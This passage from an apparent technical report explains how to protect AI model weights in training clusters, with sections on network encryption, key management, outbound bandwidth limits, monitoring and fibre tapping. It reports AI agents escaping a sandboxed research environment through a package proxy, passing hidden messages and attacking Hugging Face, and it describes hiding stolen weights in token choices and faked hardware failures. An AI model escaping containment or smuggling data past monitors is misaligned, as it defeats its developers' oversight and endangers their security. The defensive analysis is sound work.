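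A restart could easily cause a repeat, because losing power may erase a card's counter. The consortium therefore divides the 64-bit counter field into a 48-bit packet counter and a 16-bit "epoch". A card that can't recover its old counter has to contact the key manager, a central service, before it sends anything. The manager gives it a new epoch or replaces the key.

### Catching repeated packets

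A replayed packet still has a correct tag, so the receiver has to track which packets it has already accepted. This is harder when packets arrive out of order, as they can in AI networks, which often spread them over many routes. Suppose a card has received every packet up to number 1,000 except number 998. It should accept 998 when it arrives late, but reject a second copy of 997. To do this, the card keeps a map with one bit for each recent packet and rejects anything too old to be on the map. The sequence numbers also must not wrap around, so the Ultra Ethernet Consortium requires a connection to close after roughly two billion packets. A single connection running at 800 gigabits per second would reach that limit in about 88 seconds and have to reopen.

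One of Ultra Ethernet's delivery modes has no built-in protection against replays. It is for operations that can safely run twice, such as writing the same data to the same place. But if newer gradients have since arrived at that address, a replayed packet could overwrite them with old ones. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium suggests adding a check in the application, changing keys more often, or turning the mode off.

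### How long a key lasts

A card sending 4,096-byte packets at 800 gigabits per second sends

$$\frac{800 \times 10^9}{4{,}096 \times 8} \approx 24.4 \text{ million packets per second.}$$

Araujo and colleagues give about 25 million for the same speed. A 32-bit counter, which the original versions of several network encryption standards use, has $2^{32}$ values and runs out in about 176 seconds.

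Longer counters solve that problem, but a key still has to be replaced well before a long counter runs out, because each packet encrypted under the key slightly improves an attacker's odds of breaking the protection. While writing its standard, the consortium settled on a limit of $2^{27}$ to $2^{34.5}$ packets per key, depending on assumptions about the attacker.

| Limit | Packets | Time at full speed |
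|---|---|---|
| Strictest limit for one key | $2^{27}$ | 5.5 seconds |
| 32-bit counter | $2^{32}$ | 176 seconds |
| Loosest limit for one key | $2^{34.5}$ | 17 minutes |
| 48-bit counter | $2^{48}$ | 133 days |
| 64-bit counter | $2^{64}$ | About 24,000 years |

Ultra Ethernet cards can change keys this often without exchanging any messages. Both ends calculate the working key from a longer-lived key and the upper part of the packet counter, so both switch to a new key when that part changes. In the consortium's example, this happens every $2^{32}$ packets, or every 176 seconds at full speed. That meets the loosest limit but not the strictest, which requires a new key every few seconds.

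### Four protocols compared

MACsec encrypts traffic on one cable at a time. Each switch decrypts the packet, reads its address and encrypts it again for the next cable. MACsec therefore protects data from a tap on a cable but not from an intruder in a switch. The largest two-tier network that Araujo and colleagues describe joins 131,072 accelerators through eight parallel networks, each with 512 lower and 256 upper switches. If MACsec protected every cable, all 6,144 switches would still handle unencrypted data.

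IPsec, PSP and Ultra Ethernet's security layer encrypt traffic end to end, so the switches never need the keys. IPsec is the oldest and most widely supported of the three. Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC* describes it as awkward for clusters that need many protected connections, or tunnels, because it stores separate security details for each one.

Google designed PSP to reduce what the receiver has to store. Each receiving card has one master key, $M$, and calculates the key for connection $i$ when it needs it:

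$$k_i = \mathrm{KDF}(M, i)$$

The receiver gives $k_i$ to the sender when they set up the connection. Each packet then carries the number $i$, which the receiver's card uses to recompute the key. The Linux kernel documentation's *PSP Security Protocol* explains that this card never has to store a receive key for every connection. The sender still needs one key per connection, but its host can store those keys and pass the right one to its card with each packet.

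Ultra Ethernet gives a whole group of cards a shared key, which removes the long list on the sender's side as well.

| Protocol | Who holds the keys | Switches that see unencrypted data | What a network card stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec | The devices at each end of a cable | Every switch on the route | Keys for its own cables |
| IPsec | The two endpoints | None | Keys and counters for every tunnel |
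| PSP | The two endpoints | None | One master key for receiving, while the host can hold the keys for sending |
| Ultra Ethernet | Every card in the group | None | One entry for each group |

The choice also depends on the network a developer already has. RoCE is the most common way to run RDMA over Ethernet, and Semiconductor Engineering expects it to keep relying on IPsec. A network card that supports both RoCE and Ultra Ethernet would therefore need two kinds of encryption hardware.

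### Five billion keys

The safest arrangement would give every pair of endpoints its own key, so that a thief who broke into one card could read only that card's traffic. With 100,000 endpoints, the number of pairs is

$$\frac{100{,}000 \times 99{,}999}{2} = 4{,}999{,}950{,}000.$$

If every pair of cards in a 100,000-card cluster had its own key, each card would need 99,999 keys. These would take up only 3.2 megabytes at 32 bytes each, but the card would also need counters and replay records for every partner, and would have to find the right ones within nanoseconds. Replacing every key once a day would take about 58,000 key agreements per second across the cluster. Most cards exchange data with far fewer partners, though expert parallelism can involve many.

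Xia, Jiang and Yue (2026) propose a similar solution for EESP, a successor to part of IPsec, in *Stateless Encryption Profile for Enhanced Encapsulating Security Payload (EESP)*. In their design, endpoints calculate keys from a small set of root keys and information in the packet.

In Ultra Ethernet's simplest mode, all the network cards in a group encrypt with the same key, so anyone who extracts it from one card can read the whole group's traffic and pose as any member. All the cards' traffic also counts toward the limit on how much data one key can safely encrypt. If 1,000 cards sent at full speed, they would reach even the loosest such limit in about one second.

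Cluster mode deals with the wear. Each sender has its own working key, calculated from the group key $G$, the epoch $e$, the upper part of the counter $r$ and the sender's identification number $s$:

$$k_s = \mathrm{KDF}(G, e, r, s)$$

A thief who gets only $k_s$ can read one sender's traffic for a short time and can't work backwards to $G$. But every card in the group has to hold $G$ to read messages from the others, so someone who extracts $G$ from any one card can calculate all the other keys. The group is then as exposed as in the simplest mode.

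A third mode limits this risk when many clients talk to one server. The server holds $G$ and gives each client only its own key. If a storage system acted as the server, a thief who compromised one training machine could read that machine's traffic with storage but not other machines' traffic. The storage system would become a better target. This mode doesn't suit gradient averaging, where the accelerators all exchange data with each other.

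Operators can also make the groups smaller. Training traffic follows a regular pattern, so each group of accelerators that averages gradients together or passes activations along could have its own key. A card would then store a few keys instead of 99,999, and a stolen key would expose only one group's traffic. Operators would have to redraw the groups whenever engineers changed how they divided the model.

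The key manager controls which cards belong to each group. To remove a compromised card, it sends a new key to all the others. Each card can hold two keys for a group at once, so traffic continues during the change. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium leaves it to the operator to design the manager and choose how it checks each card before admitting it. A sensible design would give a group key only to a card that has just passed attestation, much as a key broker does with the key to the weights.

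### What encryption costs

Ultra Ethernet's security header is 12 to 16 bytes, according to slides from Hot Interconnects (2025), a computer networking conference. Together with the 16-byte authentication tag, it adds 0.7 to 0.8 percent to a packet carrying 4,096 bytes of data and 11 to 12.5 percent to one carrying 256 bytes, so the total overhead depends on how much of the traffic consists of small messages.

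Delay is harder to estimate. Araujo and colleagues measured 5.09 microseconds for a tiny message between two servers on the same lower switches, and 6.54 microseconds when it also had to cross an upper switch. If encrypting and decrypting a packet once added 0.1 microseconds, a figure chosen only for illustration, end-to-end encryption would add about 1.5 percent to the delay on the longer route. MACsec would add about 6 percent, because it repeats the work on each of the route's four cables. Large transfers would slow down less, because network cards can encrypt one packet while sending another.

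Google's experience shows why encryption belongs in hardware. Google Cloud reported in 2022 that encryption had used about 0.7 percent of the company's total processing power before Google moved it onto network cards. Google has since built Falcon, a transport protocol that runs mostly on the network card. Singhvi (2025) describes a version that supports RDMA on a 200-gigabit card. Speakers at Netdev, a Linux networking conference, said that Falcon encrypts and authenticates all its users' data, separately for each connection.

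Falcon is good evidence that encrypted RDMA works at 200 gigabits per second. The newest network cards run at 800, and the evidence at that speed comes mostly from companies selling the technology. Rambus' *Multi-channel Ultra Ethernet TSS Transform Engine (UET-TSS-IP-69)* advertises a circuit design that can encrypt Ultra Ethernet traffic at up to 1.6 terabits per second, but a design's rated speed is weak evidence of how a training run would perform.

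No operator or card maker appears to have published a comparison of the same large training run with and without network encryption, or a figure for the extra electricity that encryption uses. The 16 percent slowdown on four accelerators with encrypted NVLink suggests that encryption may slow work even when it is done in hardware. But that figure is a poor guide to the slowdown on the cluster network, because NVLink is much faster and uses different circuits.

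### What large operators use

In 2022, Google said it used PSP for traffic within and between its data centres, IPsec between sites where it needed to work with other companies' equipment, and TLS for connections to users. The statement covers Google's traffic in general and doesn't mention the networks that connect its accelerators during training, so it is only indirect evidence about those.

OpenAI has published much more about how its training network works than about how it protects the data. In May 2026 it released Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC), a protocol it developed with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) says that MRC runs on all the company's largest supercomputers with Nvidia GB200 chips, including the one in Abilene, Texas, and on Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputers. OpenAI has used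 MRC to train several of its models.

MRC is a modified form of RoCE that sends the packets of a single transfer over hundreds of routes at once. If a route fails, the network card stops using it within microseconds, and the training run continues. *The Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Transport* (Sohan, Spada and colleagues, 2026) lists 21 required and optional features, all concerning routing, reliability or congestion. None of them encrypts or authenticates packets. MRC borrows several features from Ultra Ethernet, but the list doesn't include Ultra Ethernet's encryption.

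OpenAI doesn't mention encryption in its announcement either. The traffic may still be encrypted, because an operator could add MACsec or another form of encryption underneath MRC. The designers knew about the attacks on RDMA, since Torsten Hoefler co-wrote *ReDMArk* and both papers on MRC.

If the operator adds no encryption, MRC gives an eavesdropper more chances to learn a remote key. RoCE normally includes the memory address and remote key only at the start of a transfer. MRC includes them in every packet so that the receiving card can write packets to memory in whatever order they arrive. A tap that captured any one of these packets would reveal the key to the memory region it was addressed to.

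Spreading the packets out, however, makes the data harder to copy. Each connection typically uses 128 to 256 routes, so a tap on one cable between switches would catch around 1 percent of its packets or less. An eavesdropper might piece together more over many training steps, since the weights change only slightly from one step to the next. A tap next to a server would catch much more. On a card with eight ports, the cable to each port carries about an eighth of the card's traffic, and a device inside the card could read all of it.

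MRC also lets a card tell its partners that one of its ports has failed, so they stop sending data to that port. Sohan and colleagues explain that cards process these messages without reference to any particular connection. Unless another layer authenticates the messages, a false sender might be able to slow a training run by reporting failures that never happened.

### What encryption leaves open

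Encryption on the network card protects data only after it reaches the card. Ultra Ethernet protects data between cards, and the consortium leaves the path between the card and the accelerator to other standards. An intruder who controls the card can therefore read the data before the card encrypts it. Encryption by the accelerators themselves, as the draft SL5 Standard requires in weight enclaves, would prevent this because the network card would never have the keys. On current Nvidia servers, however, the staging buffer slows transfers encrypted this way.

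A compromised server can also misuse its access without breaking any encryption. If it belongs to the training run, the other servers will send it gradients and weight slices and accept what it sends back. A malicious gradient from that server will carry a valid authentication tag, so developers need other checks to catch it, such as looking for gradients of unusual size. An attacker who knows those checks can try to craft gradients that pass them.

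Encrypted packets still show which machines are communicating, when, and how much they send. Training produces regular bursts of traffic, so an eavesdropper could work out how long each step takes, how many servers take part and when a run stops. Transfer sizes might also reveal how the developer has divided the model. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium explicitly excludes this kind of analysis from its threat model. Operators could hide the pattern by sending dummy data in quiet periods, but that would use electricity and could delay real traffic.

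Some parts of a packet remain unprotected because switches must be able to change them. An overloaded switch can mark packets to tell senders to slow down, or cut off a packet's data and forward only the beginning. Cutting the packet removes its authentication tag, so the receiver can't check who sent it. Ultra Ethernet allows network cards to use a shortened packet only as a sign of congestion, which prevents it from corrupting memory. A malicious switch could still slow training by sending false congestion signals.

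The protection against forgery brings a similar risk. An attacker learns a little from each failed attempt to forge a tag, so the consortium requires a card to drop all of a group's traffic once it has received too many invalid packets. Someone who can inject enough invalid packets could trigger this cut-off and interrupt the training run. If the operator raises the threshold, the run becomes harder to interrupt, but the attacker gets more attempts at forgery.

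Encryption is also optional in Ultra Ethernet, and a network card must be able to handle encrypted and unencrypted traffic at the same time. The card marks unencrypted packets as unauthenticated, but a service that ignored the mark would still accept them. Operators therefore need to check that encryption is switched on and test that their software rejects unencrypted packets. The latest revision doesn't change this. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes* (2026) list only one change to the security layer, a clarification of how cards create a secret mask for the nonce.

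Finally, an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic and decrypt it later if they steal the key. A single 800-gigabit connection carries about 60 petabytes in a week, so recording everything is impractical, but 20 seconds of the right traffic could contain a complete copy of the weights. Changing the working key often doesn't help if the eavesdropper gets the group key, because they can use it to regenerate every working key derived from it. The operator has to regularly replace the group key with a new, unrelated one and erase the old one from every card and from the key manager, including its backups.

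## Limiting what a network intruder can take

Encrypting traffic between machines doesn't stop an intruder who has logged in with an employee's password or taken over a server in the training run. Other controls have to limit which machines the intruder can reach, which files they can open and how fast they can send data out of the building.

### How cheap a break-in has become

AI models can now do much of an intruder's work. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. They succeeded in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded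 in all 12 of its attempts, and that the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

AI models have quickly become better at attacking networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to get through the AI Security Institute's earlier test, a small and weakly defended network, though it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

The December test favoured the attacker. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A real security team might have noticed the intruder and cut off its access. The test also didn't measure whether a model could get terabytes of weights out of a training cluster, because Zero Energy simulates a company's network.

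Even so, a $168 run is well within the $1,000 budget that RAND assigned to its weakest attacker, and a criminal group with $1 million could pay for nearly 6,000 runs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). It makes sense for an AI developer to assume that somebody will get in and to plan for what happens next.

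### Separating the networks

An intruder usually starts somewhere unimportant, such as a salesperson's laptop, and moves from machine to machine. Operators can slow this down by dividing their systems into several networks:

| Network | What it connects | Who needs it | What an intruder could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Laptops, email, business software | All staff | Passwords, plans, personal details |
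| Management | Management controllers, switch settings | A few administrators | Control of the servers |
| Research | Code, experiments, less sensitive models | Researchers | Research ideas, and a chance to alter code that will later run beside the weights |
| Weight-holding | Training servers, checkpoint storage | Approved programs and very few people | The weights |

A machine on one network can reach another network only through a gateway, which blocks all traffic except approved kinds. The separation is strongest when each network has its own cables and switches. Sharing switches is cheaper, but the separation then depends on configuring them correctly.

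In October 2026, AI agents run by Cathedral, a security start-up, tested Anthropic's defences uninvited and got into its business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*. Cathedral said its agents had found paths into sales, human resources and IT systems, according to Chowdhary (2026) in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, describes Cathedral as linked to DOGE, the US government cost-cutting effort that Musk once led.

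Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) lists meeting notes, pay and job-offer details, and Slack messages among the data involved. Anthropic said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day. It also said nobody had reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

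The outcome fits a network that keeps its office systems separate from its weights. But it is weak evidence that the barrier would hold, because even a weak barrier could have produced the same outcome if nobody seriously attacked it. The stolen data could also help a later attack. For example, salary details could help a spy agency choose which technician to bribe.

Many separation failures come from simple mistakes. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes how the research company SemiAnalysis tested 32 clusters from 25 cloud providers, mostly smaller companies that rent out accelerators. Between April and July 2026, the testers looked for wrong settings and known flaws, some of which had been public for more than three years.

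One provider had given the testers their own InfiniBand partition but left the default one active, so they could see 532 machines and other endpoints, some of which belonged to other customers. Another had built its monitoring dashboard around a key that could read the logs and performance data of every customer, including banks and a national intelligence agency. In the worst case, outdated software and bad settings together let one customer run code on another's machines, which the testers demonstrated using two accounts of their own. The providers have since fixed the problems or confirmed in writing that they were doing so.

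These examples don't show how common each failure is. Frontier developers that rent from such companies generally take whole machines and give the provider read-only access to its own systems, which avoids the riskiest kinds of sharing. They may still depend on the provider to keep the management and storage networks apart.

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were OpenAI models that had first escaped from a research environment with no internet access. According to Nanos and colleagues' reconstruction, the environment could fetch software packages through a proxy server. Starting on 8 May, agents found flaws in the proxy and began leaving each other messages on it. By 26 May they were using it to reach the internet. OpenAI discovered this on 4 July, after the agents had used the proxy so heavily that it broke. The company patched it, but four days later the agents had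 found another way through. The attack on Hugging Face began on 9 July.

The proxy was there because researchers need software packages. But a service that both sides of a boundary can reach is part of that boundary, and OpenAI's proxy was easier to break than a firewall.

### Rules in the network card

An intruder who controls a server's operating system can turn off a firewall running on it. A DPU, a network card with its own processor, can apply the firewall rules instead. For example, it might let a training server exchange data only with the storage system and the other servers in its run. The card would then drop anything an intruder on the host tried to send elsewhere.

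This works only if the host can't change the card's rules. By default, Nvidia's BlueField DPUs let the host's administrator connect to the card's processor and reinstall its software. An intruder who gains administrator rights on the host can do the same. Nvidia also offers a "zero-trust" mode that blocks this access, but the operator has to choose it. In early checks of a handful of providers, Nanos and colleagues found at least one host where the connection was open.

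After an intrusion, an operator has to wipe the server's drives and also reinstall the card's software and firmware. Even zero-trust mode depends on the card itself being sound, and Lyakhov's malicious startup code showed that an attacker can sometimes get past the card's secure boot.

### Two people for one file

Separation doesn't stop an intruder who has the password of someone who is allowed in. With two-person approval, one stolen account is not enough. Anthropic described its version in a May 2025 report on AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections it had just adopted. An employee who needs the weights logs in with a physical security key and gives a reason, and a second person has to approve the request. The permission expires automatically.

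An administrator could bypass a rule that exists only in software. Thiergart and colleagues therefore suggest splitting the key itself as one option. The simplest way is to choose a random string $a$ as long as the key $k$ and calculate

$$b = k \oplus a$$

The key is split into two strings, $a$ and $b$, held by different people. Each string looks random by itself, but $a \oplus b$ recovers the key. For operations on weights, the draft also requires at least one of the two people to hold the highest of its five staff clearances.

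Suppose an attacker has a 5 percent chance of taking over any given employee's account. If takeovers were independent, the chance of taking over two particular employees' accounts would be 0.25 percent, or 1 in 400. But the two employees probably use the same type of laptop and the same login system, so one malicious update could compromise both accounts at once.

Two-person approval also applies only to actions people take. Training servers read the weights constantly, and nobody can approve each read, so an intruder who controls one of those servers can read them without approval.

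### The weight enclave

The draft SL5 Standard limits what a network intruder can take by isolating servers. Control SC-7(21) puts every system that needs direct access to the most sensitive weights into a weight enclave, which must be in a single building. These include systems for training, fine-tuning and running the models, and studying their inner workings. Everything else stays in the wider SL5 network, which has no outside connection.

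Thiergart and colleagues call the enclaves "air-gapped", although code, requests and answers cross a controlled boundary between each enclave and the wider network. The enclaves run only software that the developer has tested and signed, and nobody may write and run code interactively inside them. An intruder who took over a researcher's account could submit a malicious program, but it would have to pass review before it could reach the weights.

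This would be a big change for researchers. Someone with a new training method would write it outside the enclave, try it on a less sensitive model, send it for review and signing, and wait for the results. If each review took an hour, an engineer who now tries 20 fixes a day could try about eight. The draft reduces this burden by letting AI systems run experiments without full human review in confined environments in the wider network, where they cannot reach the protected weights.

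The rules make malicious code harder to bring in, but reviewers may still miss it, and approved code may still have flaws. The draft therefore also limits how much data can leave.

### A ceiling on outgoing data

The time a thief needs to send the weights out is

$$t = \frac{N \times b}{R}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $b$ is the number of bits in each, and $R$ is the speed of the connection in bits per second. One trillion 16-bit weights come to 16 trillion bits, or 2 terabytes. Compressing each weight to 4 bits usually makes the model only slightly worse and cuts the time to a quarter.

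| Outgoing speed | 16-bit weights (2 TB) | 4-bit weights (500 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 160 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 67 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |

An intruder could finish copying the weights before anyone could read the alert at the highest transfer speed, while defenders would have weeks or months to notice at the lowest. An intruder willing to accept a worse model could shorten that time by compressing the weights further.

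Control SC-7(10) in the draft requires hardware to enforce the limit, because an intruder with administrator rights could raise a limit set in software. A link that physically can't carry more than 1 megabit per second stays slow whoever controls the computers at each end. Thiergart and colleagues describe the hardware limit as the hard cap that still works if every other defence fails or nobody detects the theft. They leave the speed to be set according to the model's size and the expected attacker.

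Data can come in faster than it goes out, but a limit on outgoing traffic still restricts how fast. Under TCP, the usual protocol for moving files, the receiver typically sends a short acknowledgement for every two packets. Receiving a training dataset at 1 gigabit per second could therefore generate more than 20 megabits per second of outgoing traffic, well over a limit of 1 megabit per second. Developers can avoid this with one-way links, whose hardware carries data only inwards, but the sender then can't tell whether everything arrived.

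In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary" limits on outgoing data as part of its ASL-3 protections. It hoped to lower them until even an attacker who had broken deep into its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed. Setting the limits had also forced Anthropic to learn how data was leaving its systems, which had already helped it detect and respond to problems. The company thought it might eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection, and saw the limits as preparation for that.

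ASL-3 isn't meant to stop state hackers who specifically target Anthropic, or insiders with direct access to the weights. The SL5 draft requires the same kind of control to withstand much stronger attackers.

OpenAI's later statement was more general. While its Astra model was still in development, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the top level of cyber capability in its safety framework. It said it had responded by scaling up testing of its safeguards and security controls. No frontier developer appears to have published its outbound rate limit or the results of an attempt to get weights past it.

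### Several exits at once

A limit on each connection means little if there are many connections. An intruder who can use several at once adds up their speeds:

$$t = \frac{N \times b}{R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_n}$$

With 20 exits at 1 megabit per second each, a thief could copy out a 2-terabyte model in about nine days instead of 185, and a 4-bit copy in just over two. The limit therefore has to apply to the combined traffic across the whole boundary. If several enclaves hold copies of the same model, it has to cover all of them together, because a thief could take a different part from each.

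Someone could also carry the model out on physical storage. A 4-bit copy would fit on a memory card the size of a fingernail. Under the draft, transfers too large for the limit travel on encrypted drives, so a developer that slows its network connections has to guard its drives more carefully.

A low bandwidth limit also does not protect small secrets. At 1 megabit per second, 100 megabytes of research code would take 13 minutes to send, and the 32-byte key to an encrypted checkpoint would take less than a thousandth of a second.

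### When a model talks too much

A model is useful only if its answers can leave the enclave, so the limit can't be lower than the answers require. Thiergart and colleagues say the approach therefore works only when the model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and that developers who don't meet this condition need other controls.

Whether it is true depends on how the developer uses the model. Recording each token takes at most about 17 bits if the model chooses from a list of about 150,000. The examples below assume 2 terabytes of weights and a limit just high enough to let the model's answers through.

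| Use | Tokens leaving per second | Limit needed | Time to send the weights | Time at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 AI researchers at 50 tokens per second each | 500,000 | 8.5 Mb/s | 22 days | 5.4 days |
| The same, if 95% of the tokens stay inside | 25,000 | 0.43 Mb/s | 436 days | 109 days |
| A public service on 200,000 accelerators | 400 million | 6.8 Gb/s | 39 minutes | 10 minutes |

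The second row applies one of the draft's suggestions. A reasoning model writes many tokens before it answers, and a developer can delete them before the answer crosses the boundary. The developer can also summarise results inside the enclave. Both measures make the model slightly less convenient, since researchers sometimes want to read the reasoning.

For the public service, the limit is almost useless on its own. Real services send even more data because they typically wrap each token in about 200 bytes of formatting. That would raise outgoing traffic to 640 gigabits per second, enough to send 2 terabytes in 25 seconds. Outbound limits are much better suited to the internal use that the SL5 draft is written for than to selling access.

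Models that produce video are another hard case. A video model with 20 billion 16-bit weights takes up 40 gigabytes. A link just fast enough for one 8-megabit-per-second video stream could carry the whole model out in about 11 hours.

### Hiding weights in ordinary answers

An intruder might hide stolen weights inside normal-looking answers, because customers would complain if they received scrambled data. Language models usually choose each token partly at random from several likely ones, and an intruder who controls that choice can use it to encode the weights. For example, choosing "big" could mean 0 and choosing "large" could mean 1, without the reader noticing.

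A checker can rerun the model with the same random numbers and see whether it produces the same tokens. But small rounding differences between runs leave some doubt, and a thief can hide data in that doubt. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, put the remaining capacity at about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 fully used accelerators, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, this gives

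$$200{,}000 \times 2{,}000 \times 0.1 = 40 \text{ million bits per second.}$$

At that speed, 1 terabyte would take a little over two days, and 2 terabytes less than five. Without the reruns, the hidden channel could be at least 200 times faster.

This worst case assumes that the people hiding the data run the data centre and see all the traffic. An outside thief would have to collect the answers, probably by posing as many customers. If the thief's accounts received 1 percent of all answers, stealing 2 terabytes would take about 463 days with the reruns, but possibly only two or three days without them. For a busy public service, checking outputs therefore matters far more than the speed limit.

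The best fix is to remove the rounding differences, so that a checker could treat any mismatch as suspicious. Recent systems can produce identical results on identical hardware under fixed conditions, and DeepSeek has published software that does this for a large model with little reported loss of speed.

### Watching the traffic

Traffic monitoring looks for theft in progress. Software records how much data each machine normally sends, when, and to whom, and raises an alert if the pattern changes. It may also look for "beaconing", the regular short messages that malicious software sends to its controller. Anthropic lists automatic alerts among its ASL-3 measures, along with decoys that attract and expose intruders.

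Monitoring works much better when outgoing traffic is limited to a low rate. Suppose an alert sounds when outgoing traffic rises 20 percent above normal. On a boundary that normally carries 50 gigabits per second, a thief could add just under 10 gigabits per second without triggering the alert and take 2 terabytes in about 27 minutes. If normal traffic were 0.5 megabits per second, the thief could add just under 0.1 megabits per second, and the theft would take about five years.

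The limit also sets how long defenders have. A thief who goes undetected for a time $T$ can take at most $R \times T$ bits. The July intrusions give some idea of realistic detection times. Hugging Face took four days to detect the agents in its systems, and OpenAI took 57 days to discover what its agents were doing with the proxy. Those agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, but a thief could have used the same time to copy weights:

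| Time before detection | Data sent at 1 Mb/s | Data sent at 100 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 43 GB | 4.3 TB |
| 57 days | 616 GB | 62 TB |

At 1 megabit per second, the thief could take less than a tenth of a 4-bit copy of the trillion-weight model in four days, but all of it in 57 days. A developer that expects to need two months to notice an intruder should set the limit even lower, or add up each machine's outgoing data over weeks to detect slow leaks.

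Automatic blocking makes the response faster, but it also lets an attacker interrupt research by setting off false alarms.

### Recording the traffic for an inspector

The proposal by Cankaya and colleagues, published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, would record everything that enters or leaves a data centre. It is meant for a future international agreement on AI, in which an inspector wants to know that a data centre did no undeclared work. The inspector doesn't trust the operator, and the operator doesn't want to show the inspector its secrets. Their "Secure Gateway Device" would sit on every link to the outside:

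1. It overwrites the parts of each packet's header where someone could hide a message. It fills some of them with random numbers, which the operator and the inspector generate jointly so that neither can choose them.
2. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing reveals very little.
3. It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the inspector. A passive splitter in the fibre lets the operator confirm that nothing else is going out.
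4. Later, the inspector can pick any hash and ask for the original data. A secure facility checks that the data matches the hash and the declared work, without showing it to the inspector.

The hashes would be of limited use against a thief. The device records a packet's contents and then lets the packet through, so an investigator might learn which data left but couldn't get it back. The first two steps would help more because they close hidden channels that an outside intruder could also use.

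So far this is only a design. The researchers' software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical data centre link carries 100 gigabits. Other groups have built header-cleaning equipment that runs at full speed, so this part looks feasible. The design assumes that guards or sensors would stop anyone from setting up a second way out, such as a hidden radio.

Even if every defense worked, a very slow channel would remain. An operator, or an intruder with enough control, could send information by faking hardware failures and choosing when each one cuts off an answer. In a cluster of 200,000 accelerators, about 96 failures a day would look normal, and each could carry about 13 bits. At that rate, sending two terabytes would take about 35 million years, but sending a 256-bit key would take about five hours.

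## Protecting the fibre links between sites

A limit on outgoing data works best when no large transfers have to leave the building. Training across several sites requires such transfers, because the sites exchange terabytes at a time over fibre that runs far outside their secured perimeters.

Developers link sites because one site can't give them enough land and power. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes two data centres, both called Fairwater, that work on the same training job over a dedicated network. Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, says the largest models now need "not just one datacenter, not two, but multiples of that". The Atlanta site opened in October 2025, roughly 700 miles from the one in Wisconsin, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*. Microsoft's *Infinite scale*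 (2025) explains that the network also reaches older AI supercomputers. It uses 120,000 miles of fibre, some new and some bought years ago for other purposes.

Google builds its campuses close together. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) described three sites about 15 miles apart around Omaha and Council Bluffs, a fourth about 50 miles away in Lincoln, and another group around Columbus, Ohio. The paper forecast that each group would reach about a gigawatt by 2025 or 2026. Google had already trained Gemini 1 Ultra across several data centres.

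Longer links are slower and have more places where someone could access the optical signal. Fibre normally needs an amplifier about every 80 kilometres. The table gives straight-line distances in every row except the last, and real routes are longer.

| Link | Distance | Round trip through the fibre | Amplifier sites on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, around Omaha | 24 km | 0.24 ms | None |
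| Google, Omaha to Lincoln | 80 km | 0.8 ms | None or one |
| Microsoft, Wisconsin to Atlanta | 1,130 km | 11 ms | About 14 |
| US east coast to west coast | 4,500 km | 43 ms | About 56 |

These links carry checkpoints and training data as well as gradients or accumulated weight changes. A fibre carrying 25 wavelengths at 800 gigabits per second each could move the 2 terabytes of gradients from a trillion-weight model in 0.8 seconds.

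An attacker who only wants to stop training can cut the cable. Russinovich points out that if any part of the exchange is slow, all the other accelerators sit idle. Encryption doesn't protect against a cut, so operators need a second cable on a different route.

### How light gets out of a fibre

Light stays inside a fibre's glass core while the fibre is fairly straight. At a tight bend, some of it leaks out through the side, where an attacker can collect it with a detector without cutting the glass. A splitter sends a fixed share of the light down a second fibre, but installing one briefly interrupts the link. *Physical Layer Components Security Risks in Optical Fiber Infrastructures* (Spurny, Munster and colleagues, 2022) also examines leakage and crosstalk in legitimate components, such as splitters and the multiplexers that combine several wavelengths in one fibre.

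Tapping a fibre by bending it takes little equipment. *Machine Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Optical Fiber Monitoring* (2022) rates a commercially available clip-on device as the easiest way to tap a fibre unnoticed. It also repeats a report of an illegal eavesdropping device found on Verizon's network in 2003, apparently placed to read a mutual fund company's results before publication.

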